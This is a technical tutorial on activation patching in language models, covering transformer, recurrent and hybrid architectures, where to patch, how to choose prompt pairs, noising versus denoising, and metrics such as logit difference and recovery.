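# Locating computation in sequence models by patching at module boundaries

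## The parts of a sequence model and what patching does to them

Activation patching is a technique for locating the information a neural network uses to produce an output and tracing its route through the network. An experimenter runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies an internal value (an activation) from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the activation carried information that the output depends on. Most of this work concerns language models, which take text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one.

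A language model consists of modules that pass vectors to one another. In this report, a port is a point where one module's output becomes another's input. Ports are convenient places to patch because everything a module contributes to the rest of the model passes through one.

### From token to prediction

When a model continues the prompt "cherry=steel, mango=wood, carrot=red. The value of mango is" with "wood", it first turns each token into a vector by looking it up in a table called the embedding. In Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, each vector has 4,096 numbers and the table has 248,320 rows, according to its model card. At this stage the vector for the last token, "is", contains nothing about mangoes or wood, so the information that makes "wood" the likely next word has to reach that position later.

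It gets there by addition. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding and to which each module adds its output. The model is a stack of blocks (32 of them in Qwen3.5-9B), and a block usually makes two additions. If $x_t^{(\ell-1)}$ is the vector that enters block $\ell$ at position $t$, then

$$u_t = x_t^{(\ell-1)} + m_t, \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Mix}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x_1^{(\ell-1)}), \dots, \mathrm{Norm}(x_t^{(\ell-1)})\big)$$

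$$x_t^{(\ell)} = u_t + c_t, \qquad c_t = \mathrm{Chan}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(u_t)\big)$$

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before a module receives it. Mix is the sequence mixer, the only module in the block that takes input from other positions. In a decoder (a model that predicts text from left to right), it takes input only from its own position and earlier ones. Chan is the channel mixer, which transforms each position separately. It is usually an MLP, which consists of two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them. The fact that mango goes with wood can therefore reach the last position only through a sequence mixer in some layer.

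Not every model has both parts. Mamba is a recurrent design, and the small Mamba models trained for comparison in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) have no channel mixer.

After the last block, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

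The final vector is the sum of the embedding and all the $m$'s and $c$'s, so the scores can be split into a direct contribution from each module if the final normalisation is held fixed. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) splits the scores this way. Modules also affect the scores indirectly. What layer 5 adds to the stream feeds layers 6 to 32, which might amplify it, cancel it or turn it into something else. Patching captures both the direct and indirect effects, because the later layers recompute their outputs from the altered stream.

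### Two kinds of memory

To bring "wood" forward, the sequence mixer needs something that the earlier positions left behind. Current models use two designs for this memory.

In softmax attention, each layer computes three vectors from its input at every token: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It stores the keys and values of all tokens in a key-value cache. The output at position $t$ is a weighted average of the stored values,

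$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj} v_j, \qquad a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the keys. If the query at the last position matches the key stored at "wood" much better than any other, nearly all the weight falls on that entry, and its value vector dominates the output.

A recurrent mixer keeps no list. It holds a matrix $S$ of fixed size and updates it at every token:

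$$S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The product $v_t k_t^{\top}$ is a matrix that associates the value with the key, and $A_t$ sets how much of the old content survives. To see why multiplying by a query gets a value back, let $A_t$ be a plain number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, as in the recurrent mixer Mamba-2, and unroll the recurrence:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} (\alpha_{j+1} \cdots \alpha_t)\,(k_j \cdot q_t)\, v_j$$

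This is again a weighted sum of values, but each weight is a dot product times a decay factor instead of a softmax weight. If the keys are orthogonal unit vectors and nothing decays, a query equal to $k_j$ returns exactly $v_j$. But the number of orthogonal keys is limited, and *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) points out that associations must collide once the sequence grows longer than the dimension of the matrix.

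Their own design, Gated DeltaNet, makes room more selectively:

$$r_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} k_t, \qquad S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t (v_t - r_t)\, k_t^{\top}$$

Here $r_t$ is what the faded memory returns for the key $k_t$, and $\beta_t$, also between 0 and 1, is a write strength. (When the update is multiplied out, the factor on the old state is a matrix, as $A_t$ is, but it multiplies from the right.) When $\beta_t$ is close to 1, the update replaces most of what $S$ held under $k_t$ with the new value. Mamba-2 can only fade everything at the same rate. Both designs apply a short convolution over the last few inputs before the recurrence, and *FrontierReplay* (Wang and Wang, 2026) counts the convolution's sliding window as part of the layer's state. Anyone who copies a recurrent memory from one run to another has to decide whether to copy that window too.

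According to the figures in *Tandem* (2026), the recurrent state of all 24 recurrent layers in Qwen3.5-4B takes up 50.25 MiB whatever the length of the prompt, while the cache of the 8 attention layers grows by 32 KiB per token. The cache becomes larger than the state at about 1,600 tokens.

More importantly for patching, a cache has a separate entry for each token, so an experimenter can overwrite the entries for "wood" and leave the rest alone, or cut the cache off after token 350. A recurrent state combines everything in one matrix, so it has no separate entry for "wood" to remove. The simplest patch is to replace the whole matrix as it stood after a chosen token.

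### Hybrid models

A cache allows better exact recall than a fixed-size state but takes more memory and compute, so many recent models use both. Wang and Wang list Qwen3.5, Falcon-H1, Nemotron-3, Jamba, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash among these hybrid models. Designers usually alternate the two kinds of layer, as *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) notes. Qwen3.5-9B repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet blocks and one attention block eight times. IBM's Granite 4.0-H models use proportionally less attention, with nine Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer, according to Soule and Bergmann in *IBM Granite 4.0*. The larger Granite models also replace the MLP with a mixture of experts, which is a set of small MLPs, only some of which run for each token.

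Falcon-H1 (Zuo, Khanna and colleagues, *Falcon-H1*, 2025) instead runs attention and a recurrent mixer side by side in every block. The block then concatenates the two outputs and sends them through one output projection, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic*. Patching a mixer's output in Falcon-H1 therefore replaces the contributions of both attention and recurrence, whereas in Qwen3.5 or Granite it tests only one of them, depending on the layer. Separating the two in Falcon-H1 requires patching inside the mixer.

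### The ports

With the block written as two additions, the places to patch follow from the equations.

| Port | What crosses it | What a patch there replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Block input | $x_t^{(\ell-1)}$ | Everything accumulated at position $t$ before block $\ell$ |
| Mixer input | $\mathrm{Norm}(x_t^{(\ell-1)})$ | What this sequence mixer works from at position $t$; the stream passes by unchanged |
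| Mixer output | $m_t$ | One addition to the stream, by the sequence mixer |
| Channel-mixer output | $c_t$ | One addition to the stream, by the channel mixer |
| Block output | $x_t^{(\ell)}$ | Everything accumulated at position $t$ up to and including block $\ell$ |
| Memory | Cached $k_j, v_j$, or the state $S_t$ | What one layer carries forward from earlier tokens |

Each block's output is the next block's input, so patching block outputs at every layer also covers every block input except the first, which is the embedding. The block input is easier to confuse with the mixer input. Overwriting the mixer input changes only what the mixer receives, whereas overwriting the block input also changes the copy of the stream that bypasses the mixer.

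How much a patch replaces varies a lot from row to row. Patching a block's output at some position replaces everything the host run had computed there with the donor's version. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses this kind of patch, copying the stream from one position of a run with written-out reasoning to the last position of a run that has to answer directly, so the two positions need not be the same. Patching a mixer's output replaces less, since it leaves the rest of the host's stream in place.

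Arora and colleagues patched at the input and output of every block, sequence mixer and channel mixer in both attention and recurrent models. Being able to patch at the same places in both is a large part of the case for working at ports. The equations inside Mix differ between architectures, but the vectors going in and out play the same role in all of them. Memory is the exception because its shape depends on the mixer, but it can still be patched. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) ran hybrid models with the key-value cache from one context and the recurrent state from another.

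### One patch, step by step

Suppose we want to find which layers compute that the queried key is mango rather than cherry. We use two prompts with the same dictionary and length. The donor prompt ends in "The value of cherry is", and the host prompt ends in "The value of mango is".

1. Run the donor and record the mixer output $m_t$ at the last position, in the layer under test. Left to itself, this run predicts "steel".
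2. Start the host run. Up to the layer under test, it is an ordinary forward pass.
3. At that layer, drop the $m_t$ that the host has just computed and put the donor's vector in its place. The stream is now the host's own $x_t^{(\ell-1)}$ plus the donor's $m_t$.
4. Let the run continue. Every later module computes from the altered stream.
5. Read the output. "Steel" means the patch has redirected the model and "wood" means it has not; the gap between the two logits shows smaller shifts as well.

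Step 4 is where people new to the method tend to go wrong. The experimenter fixes one vector and nothing else, so later layers have to recompute. Pasting in the donor's later activations too would simply reproduce the donor. The change can spread only upwards to later layers and rightwards to later positions, and a patch at the last position therefore leaves the host's dictionary exactly as it was, in the stream and in every cache. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) defines a patched run in this spirit: the model computes its activations in their normal order, except that at the patched locations a given value stands in for the computed one. Ferrando and colleagues write the effect as a difference between two outputs,

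$$\mathrm{diff}\big(f(x),\; f(x \mid \mathrm{do}(f^c(x) = \tilde{h}))\big)$$

where $f^c(x)$ is the activation of component $c$ on the host prompt, $\tilde{h}$ is the replacement, and "do" is the usual sign in causal inference for setting a variable by hand. A cheap check on the code is to patch the host with its own activation, which must change nothing.

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, ran this experiment on Qwen3.5-9B with dictionaries of eight pairs and 100 donor-host pairs. They patched three neighbouring Gated DeltaNet layers at a time. When they replaced the mixer outputs of layers 16 to 18 at the last position, the model gave the donor's answer in 99% of cases. None of the other seven groups had any effect.

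The first attention layer after the patch, layer 19, also shifted its attention to the entry queried in the donor. This shift would have been unnecessary if the transplanted vectors already carried the answer. It suggests that they specified which entry to look up, and that the model then retrieved the value from the host's own dictionary.

The experimenter also has to choose which run is the donor. Patching an activation from an intact prompt into a damaged one (denoising) can give different results from patching in the opposite direction (noising).

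### Origins

The method was developed between 2020 and 2022 under several names, which Ferrando and colleagues treat as referring to the same operation. In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to language models, treating an internal component as a mediator and measuring how much of an input's effect passes through it. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed interchange interventions in 2020 and 2021, swapping activations between inputs to test whether a network follows a given causal model. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for factual knowledge in GPT models. They added noise to a prompt and restored single activations from a run without the noise. The same year Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a circuit, a small set of interacting components, that lets GPT-2 small name the indirect object of a sentence. They described it largely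 in terms of attention heads.

### Why not start with heads

Heads are parallel units inside a sequence mixer, each with its own output $o_t^h$. In a small transformer they are an obvious thing to patch. The mixer combines their outputs through one shared projection,

$$m_t = W_O\,[\,o_t^1; \dots; o_t^H\,] = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\, o_t^h$$

and the second form shows that one can divide the sum exactly, head by head. So it is perfectly possible to patch a single head. But no later module ever receives a head's contribution on its own. It receives the sum, in which two heads may cancel each other or several may each supply a little of the same thing.

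Heads also overlap on the input side. In grouped-query attention, several query heads use the same keys and values to save memory. Nearly all open models now use it, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026). Qwen3.5-9B has 16 query heads per attention layer but only 4 key-value heads, so patching one set of keys affects four query heads at once. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this by patching each query head's output just before the shared projection. This works well for attention but leaves the keys and values untested.

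Recurrent mixers divide their work differently from attention. In Mamba-2, introduced in Tri Dao and Albert Gu's *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), heads share keys and queries but have different values. The Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5-9B have 32 value heads and 16 query-key heads. The original Mamba did not have multiple heads, which *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) lists among the main innovations of Mamba-2. "Head 5" is therefore a different kind of component in neighbouring layers of a hybrid model, so comparing the scores of the two heads means little. A search over heads can also miss the relevant component. In Mamba models trained on a recall task, Arora and colleagues traced the linking of keys to values largely to the short convolution.

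There are also far more heads to test than sequence mixers. Qwen3.5-9B has 896 heads, counting query heads in the attention layers and value heads in the recurrent ones, but only 32 mixers. Testing every pair would take about 401,000 patches for the heads and 496 for the mixers. Pairs and larger sets need testing because a behaviour may depend on many heads that each have little effect alone. A mixer-level patch cannot show which head is responsible, but it may narrow the search to three or four layers.

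## Choosing the prompts, the direction and the measure

Patching any module between any two prompts gives a number, and what it means depends on which prompts the experimenter compares, what they substitute for the activation, which run they alter and how they score the output. Changing just one of these choices can change the result. For example, Zhang and Nanda (2023, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*) searched GPT-2 small for the heads that complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Three of these heads copy "Mary" to the output. The search missed most of the three when the corrupted prompt changed the second "John", but almost every technique found all three when the corrupted prompt changed the first two names instead.

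### The prompt pair

A prompt like "The Colosseum is in" indicates that the language is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence is about a location. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the other prompt determines which piece of information patching traces. Patching between this prompt and "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" traces the language.

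This works because copying an activation that is the same in both runs changes nothing. Patching therefore misses any computation the prompts share, even if the model needs it. Neel Nanda's post *how to think about activation patching* lists some of what goes into completing the John and Mary sentence: detecting English, predicting that a name comes next, and accounting for John being two to three times as common as Mary. Patching reveals none of this if the prompts differ only in which name repeats. Close pairs are meant to exclude these shared steps, but as a result the modules a patch picks out are never a full list of what the behaviour depends on.

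Two prompt pairs can have the same two answers but test different things. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting, starts from "The number of a's in apple is". Replacing "apple" with "ada" changes the answer from one to two, and so does asking about p's instead of a's. Patching traces the word in the first case and the letter in the second. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) states that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". It makes a similar split for multiple-choice questions, with one set of prompts that swaps the answer symbols and another that swaps the answer contents.

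The prompts ending in "The value of cherry is" and "The value of mango is" differ in the key, the position of its entry in the dictionary, and the answer, so a patch that turns "wood" into "steel" might have carried any of the three. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) uses pairs of stories that separate them. In the donor story, the ball belongs to Alice, fact 14 puts Alice in the office, and the question is where the ball is. In the host story, Alice is in the garden, fact 14 puts Bob in the kitchen, and Carol is in the hall. A patch that carries the finished answer should push the host towards "office", one that carries Alice's name towards "garden", and one that carries the fact's position towards "kitchen". None of these should favour "hall", so subtracting the change in its logit removes any shift that affects all the places alike. In the hybrids Nemotron-H and Granite-H,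 the name had the largest effect just before the last attention layer, though the patch also carried some information about position.

A patch usually copies a vector from one run to the same position in the other, so the two prompts also need the same number of tokens and the same kind of item at each position. One extra token in a key shifts everything after it. Single-token answers help because the usual measures score only the next token. Zeng and colleagues used one-token keys and values, and made sure that each value was tokenised the same way in the dictionary and in the answer (a leading space can change the tokenisation). Longer answers are possible too. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which traces how models read numbers off bar charts, scores them by feeding in their tokens one by one and summing the log-probabilities.

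The model should also answer both prompts correctly, because otherwise there is no behaviour to restore or redirect. All four models that Zeng and colleagues tested got at least 99% of the basic recall prompts right. Kale and colleagues required a model to answer only 60% of donor and host prompts correctly before they tested it. GPT-2 XL averaged 49.0% on the factual prompts that Zhang and Nanda used, so in about half the cases the clean run had no correct answer for a patch to restore.

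### What to substitute

| Replacement | What it removes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from a matched prompt | The host's version of the changed fact | The donor's version |
| Mean over many prompts | Whatever varies among those prompts | Their average, including everything they share |
| Zero | The module's whole contribution, constant parts included | No information, though later modules may never have met a zero there |
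| Activation from a run with noisy embeddings | Information about the noised tokens | Random disturbance that spreads through the later layers |

Taking the replacement activation from a matched prompt gives the most specific test. The effect of using a mean depends heavily on which prompts are averaged. For example, averaging over questions about all eight keys removes the information about which key the prompt asks for, but keeps the information that it asks for one. Replacing the activation with zero is easiest, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, instead learns a constant, starting from the mean and using gradient descent to minimize the damage the substitution does to the model's predictions.

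The choice of replacement value can decide whether there is a finding at all. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs used to extract them than on others. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when the replacement values were activations from other prompts, but in none when they were means, and it vanished when they were zeros. The paper concludes that the resampled activations had produced the advantage. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), however, the ranking of backup heads in GPT-2 small stayed stable under zero, mean, resampled and Gaussian replacement. Trying a second replacement value takes little effort, and there seems to be no way to tell beforehand whether the result will depend on it.

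Noise needs a separate word, because it usually goes into the token embeddings rather than the module under test, as in the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar token, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 XL, the peak that earlier work had found in the middle MLPs was two to five times higher with noise. (The reverse can happen too: on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, token swaps gave the sharper peak.)

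Noise also disrupted attention inside GPT-2 small. On clean prompts, the heads that copy "Mary" put 0.58 of their attention on her name. Swapping the names exchanged the roles but kept this pattern, while noise left 0.26 of the attention on Mary and 0.21 on John. Restoring the earlier heads that steer the copying recovered 104% of the logit difference after a name swap but only 49% after noise, so noise had damaged more than the information it was meant to hide.

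### Necessary or sufficient

Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the clean activation is needed. The two tests can disagree, and Heimersheim and Nanda show why using a module C that depends on two earlier modules, A and B.

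| | Denoise A alone | Noise A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C works only if both A and B are clean | No effect, since B is still corrupted | C fails |
| C works if either A or B is clean | C works again | No effect, since B is still clean |

Denoising misses modules that work only in combination, and noising misses modules that have a substitute. A successful denoising patch also provides little evidence about earlier layers. The clean activation was computed from clean earlier activations, so restoring it can bring back the behaviour while the outputs of earlier modules stay corrupted.

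Removing a module's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, tests whether the model can do without it. Transplanting a contribution from a donor with a different answer tests whether it is enough to redirect the output. Zeng and colleagues did both in Qwen3.5-9B, and the results were almost opposite. Transplanting the mixer outputs of layers 16 to 18 redirected nearly every answer, but the model still answered every prompt correctly when those outputs were removed at every position. Removing the mixer outputs of layers 0 to 2 cut accuracy to 0.01, although transplanting them had no effect.

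The early layers preserve the identity of each token, which retrieval needs. But the donor and the host had the same dictionary and the same final words, so there was little difference for the transplant to carry over. Layers 16 to 18 determine which entry the model looks up, but later attention layers can recover the answer when layers 16 to 18 are removed. In the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has less redundancy, removing the corresponding layers reduced accuracy to 0.13.

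Redundancy alone can produce this kind of split. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised model where several components each carry enough information to flip a decision, patching any one of them flips it, but removing any one does not. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore objects to calling a successfully patched component "the" mechanism. A successful patch shows one way to control the output, and there may be others.

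In a symmetric pair, such as the cherry and mango prompts, either prompt could be the clean one, so noising in one direction is the same operation as denoising in the other. A "noising" patch here removes "mango" but also supplies "cherry", and the output may change because of what it supplies. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) therefore runs denoising in both directions on its 160 pairs and does not treat either direction as a test of necessity. A test of necessity requires removal, or a corrupted prompt on which the behaviour does not occur at all. In his post, Nanda suggests, for example, ending the sentence about John and Mary with a third name, Charlie, so that there is no repeated name to detect.

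### Scoring the output

The most common measure is the logit difference, the score of one answer minus the score of the other:

$$\mathrm{LD} = z_{\text{wood}} - z_{\text{steel}}$$

A module that raises the logits of all material words by the same amount does not change the measure. The measure also suits a model whose modules add to a residual stream, because an addition worth two logits changes it by two whatever the current total, apart from the effect of the final normalisation.

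The same change in logit difference can change the probability by very different amounts. Suppose "wood" and "steel" are the only candidates. Raising the logit difference from −5 to −3 increases the probability of "wood" from 0.7% to 4.7%. Raising it from −1 to 1 increases the probability from 27% to 73%, and raising it from 5 to 7 adds only about 0.6 percentage points. A plot of probabilities therefore exaggerates the effect of patches that move the logit difference across zero.

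Measuring probability can also hide modules that work against the correct answer. Head 10 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small lowers the score of the correct name. But in Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, that name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Their threshold for detecting a harmful head was a drop of 0.027. Patching this head lowered the probability by only 0.022, so they missed it with probability but detected it with logit difference. Log-probability doesn't have this floor, but it barely increases once the correct answer is nearly certain.

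A weakness of the logit difference is that it rises equally whether the right answer's logit goes up or the wrong answer's goes down. If it runs from −x in the corrupted run to x in the clean run, then wiping out all the logits brings it to zero, which Nanda's post notes counts as recovering half the behaviour. Looking at the two logits separately usually shows what happened. When there are more than two plausible answers, it may be better to compare against several. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for example, subtracts the mean logit of the nine other confidence levels the model could have given.

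Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes. When Zeng and colleagues removed layers 16 to 18, accuracy stayed at 1.00, but the average logit difference fell from 23.8 to 11.6 and layer 19's attention to the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. From accuracy alone, one would have concluded that the three layers played no part in the task. Measures with a threshold can also overstate a component's role, by attributing the whole effect to whichever of many small contributions happens to change the answer.

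Sometimes there is no pair of answers to compare, or the experimenter wants to know whether anything else changed. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the whole output distribution $P$ with the clean one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_v P_{\text{clean}}(v) \log \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(v)}{P(v)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Unlike the logit difference, it penalises overshooting as well as falling short, but it also picks up much variation unrelated to the task.

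### Recovery

To compare patches across prompts, experimenters express the effect as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs. For a measure $M$,

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Say the logit difference between "wood" and "steel" is 6 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, a gap of 10.

| Patched logit difference | Recovery | Reading |
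|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0% | The patch did nothing |
| 0 | 40% | Partial recovery, or plain damage to both answers |
| 1 | 50% | Halfway, and "wood" now beats "steel" |
| 8 | 120% | "Wood" leads by more than in the clean run |
| −5 | −10% | The patch moved the output the wrong way |

In noising, $R$ is 100% for the untouched run, and the damage is $1 - R$. Removal needs no corrupted prompt, so it is simpler to report the share of the clean value that remains. For layers 16 to 18, that share is 11.6/23.8, or 49%.

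*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found that when all eight worked examples in a prompt have the label "cat", Pythia-1B answers "cat" even for a description of a dog. The probability of "dog" is 0.048, against 0.443 with balanced labels. Patching three attention layers from a matched balanced prompt raised it to 0.431, which restores (0.431 − 0.048)/(0.443 − 0.048) = 97.0% of the lost probability. The paper reports 98.4%; a small discrepancy like this can arise from averaging ratios instead of dividing averages. Substituting a mean over balanced prompts gave 108.1%, which Liu attributes to a slight upward bias in mean replacement.

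Recovery often exceeds 100% when several components are patched together. In the same model, the four best heads recovered 87.6% and the eight best 129.8%. Patching the helpful components without those that oppose the answer produces this overshoot, so 130% does not indicate a better explanation than 100%. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* leaves such values unclipped, which seems right, since clipping would hide both overshoot and harmful effects.

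The formula is unreliable when the denominator is small. If the clean and corrupted runs differ by 0.1 logits, a random change of 0.2 logits shows up as 200%. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) had this problem and switched to counting how often the patched model ranks the right candidate above the wrong one. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) plots plain logit differences for its scrambled control prompts, where the denominator is close to zero.

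The denominator can be negative if the model gets a prompt wrong, in which case a patch that makes the answer worse counts as recovery. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) avoids this by taking the absolute value of the gap. Dropping those prompts is simpler, provided one reports how many were dropped.

### The two guides and later revisions

Zhang and Nanda's paper was, to their knowledge, the first systematic comparison of these choices. They recommended swapping tokens rather than adding noise, using logit difference rather than probability, and trying single layers before patching several at once. They tested only denoising, on transformers of up to 6 billion parameters. Heimersheim and Nanda's 2024 guide drew mainly on their practical experience. It advises patching between prompts in most cases where people would otherwise delete activations, being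 clear about the direction of patching, and computing several measures, at least one of them continuous and roughly linear in the logits. It recommends prompts that differ narrowly for exploring and a wide range of prompts for confirming a finished hypothesis.

Most of this advice has lasted. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), normalised logit difference is still the standard measure. The warning about noise has held up in part. *Language-Switching Triggers* compared noise with neutral words and found that the two agree in late layers but diverge in early ones. Researchers differ on removal. Kale and colleagues always substitute an activation from a matched prompt, while Zeng and colleagues used zeros for removal and got a result that no transplanted activation would have given them.

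The advice on direction has changed the most. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) describe noising as the current default and show that the two directions estimate different causal quantities. The both-or-either cases above are only one example of this difference. They ranked attention heads by their patching results in each direction and correlated the two rankings. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, and 0.919 for the John and Mary task with the names swapped. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, it fell to 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

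This is a second reason to use close pairs. The closer the prompts are, the better the two directions agree, but the less of the computation patching in either direction can detect. I expect most disagreements between published head rankings on the same task come from different choices of corrupted prompt, though nobody seems to have checked this.

### A recall task to try

The following design takes its basic form from Zeng and colleagues and needs only an open model and a few hundred short prompts.

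1. Collect about 40 keys (fruit, vegetables, spices) and 40 values (colours, materials). Keep the words that are a single token both in the dictionary and in the answer.
2. Build 100 dictionaries of eight random pairs. For each, write two prompts that differ only in the queried key, and check that they have the same number of tokens.
3. Run all the prompts without patching. Keep the pairs where both correct values rank first in the whole vocabulary, and note how many pairs drop out.
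4. Make a twin of each pair with the two values exchanged, so that cherry=steel and mango=wood become cherry=wood and mango=steel. Averaging the correct-minus-alternative logit difference over the twins cancels any general preference for "wood" over "steel".
5. Add a prompt that asks about a key missing from the dictionary. "Wood" and "steel" should then score about the same, so the corrupted logit difference starts near zero, and a patch that merely flattens the logits no longer looks like recovery. This is the prompt to use for noising.
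6. For some donors, shuffle the dictionary. If a transplant at the last position carries the key, the host should return that key's value. If it carries a position, the host should return whatever stands at that position in its own dictionary.
7. Besides patching a run with its own activation, test the code by patching the output of the last block at the last position. This must give exactly 100% recovery, because the logits depend on nothing else.
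8. For every patch, save both logits, the top token and the divergence from the clean output, prompt by prompt. With 100 pairs, the standard error on a success rate is at most 5 percentage points, so a difference of 3 points between two layers means little.

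## Patching the inputs and outputs of blocks and mixers

After choosing a prompt pair and a measure, the experimenter must choose where to patch. Experimenters usually start with a sweep, in which they patch one port at one token position in one layer, record the recovery, and repeat for every combination. The results form a map for each port, with layers on one axis and positions on the other. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream, the coarsest port, and then moving to single modules.

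### Reading the map

For a 40-token prompt in Qwen3.5-9B, a sweep over the outputs of all blocks, sequence mixers and channel mixers takes 3,840 patched runs per prompt pair. Most of these runs are usually unnecessary. In a decoder, activations before the first changed token are identical for both prompts, so patching them has no effect. For the prompts ending in "The value of cherry is" and "The value of mango is", activations differ only from the queried key onwards, so the sweep needs only two positions, the key and "is", and 192 runs.

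The values at two corners of the residual-stream map are also known beforehand. If the prompts differ in a single token, restoring its embedding turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so recovery is 100%. Recovery is also 100% at the last position after the last block. In any model, the information starts at the first corner and ends at the second, and the experimenter wants to see the route between them.

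*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) maps such a route in a model that must use names in the prompt to pick the correct description. The corrupted prompt swaps the names. Restoring the name tokens repairs the choice up to about layer 13, and restoring certain marker tokens repairs it from layer 16 onwards (from layer 19 on prompt formats held out from the analysis). Between layers 13 and 16, attention moves the information from the names to the markers. Restoring the markers before layer 13 has no effect, because attention then copies the corrupted information into them again. Restoring the names after layer 16 has no effect either, because the markers have already received the corrupted information.

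The map also depends on which token the experimenter corrupts. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer model to compute $s_2 = x_1x_2 + 1$ and then $s_3 = s_2x_3 + 1$, both modulo 50. Between the inputs and the answer, the model has a start marker and six "latent thought" positions, where it can compute without writing text.

With $x_3$ corrupted, restoring the stream at the latent positions recovered 0% of the lost accuracy, while restoring it at the answer position after the second layer recovered 100%. With $x_2$ corrupted, recovery was 100% at the start marker, about 80% at the first latent position and about 70% at the second, then dropped to zero. So $x_3$ goes more or less directly to the answer position, while $x_2$ passes through the early latent positions.

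The later latent positions contain information about $x_2$ even though the map shows zeros there. Liang and Pan could decode $s_2$ from the stream at all six positions, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71. The map shows zeros because restoring a late position by itself is not enough. The earlier positions stay corrupted, and the answer position gets $s_2$ mainly from the first four.

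### Stream patches and mixer patches

A patch on a block's output and a patch on its mixer's output can give very different results at the same layer and position. Write $\Delta$ for the donor's value minus the host's, and $m_t^{(i)}$ and $c_t^{(i)}$ for the additions that the two mixers of block $i$ make at position $t$. Patching the output of block $\ell$ shifts the host's stream by

$$\Delta x_t^{(\ell)} = \Delta x_t^{(0)} + \sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\left(\Delta m_t^{(i)} + \Delta c_t^{(i)}\right)$$

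whereas patching the output of its sequence mixer shifts the stream by $\Delta m_t^{(\ell)}$ alone.

Suppose eight sequence mixers each add an eighth of the evidence for "wood" at the last position, and nothing else affects the result. Patching the stream after the eighth mixer recovers all the evidence, but patching any one mixer recovers only 12.5%, because the stream holds the total accumulated by that layer and each mixer adds only its own share.

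A high value in the stream can also mean only that the patched vector was carried forward. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models cope with corrupted inputs, separated the attention output from the full stream in a 10-layer model. At corrupted positions in the first layer, most of the effect came from the connection that bypasses the attention module, which carried the clean vector on to later layers.

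Patching the stream one position at a time cannot show that a channel mixer is involved. The channel mixer's output $c_t$ at position $t$ depends only on $u_t$, the stream at that position after the sequence mixer adds its output. Given the clean $u_t$, the channel mixer computes the clean $c_t$, so patching the stream just before the channel mixer produces the same run as patching it just after.

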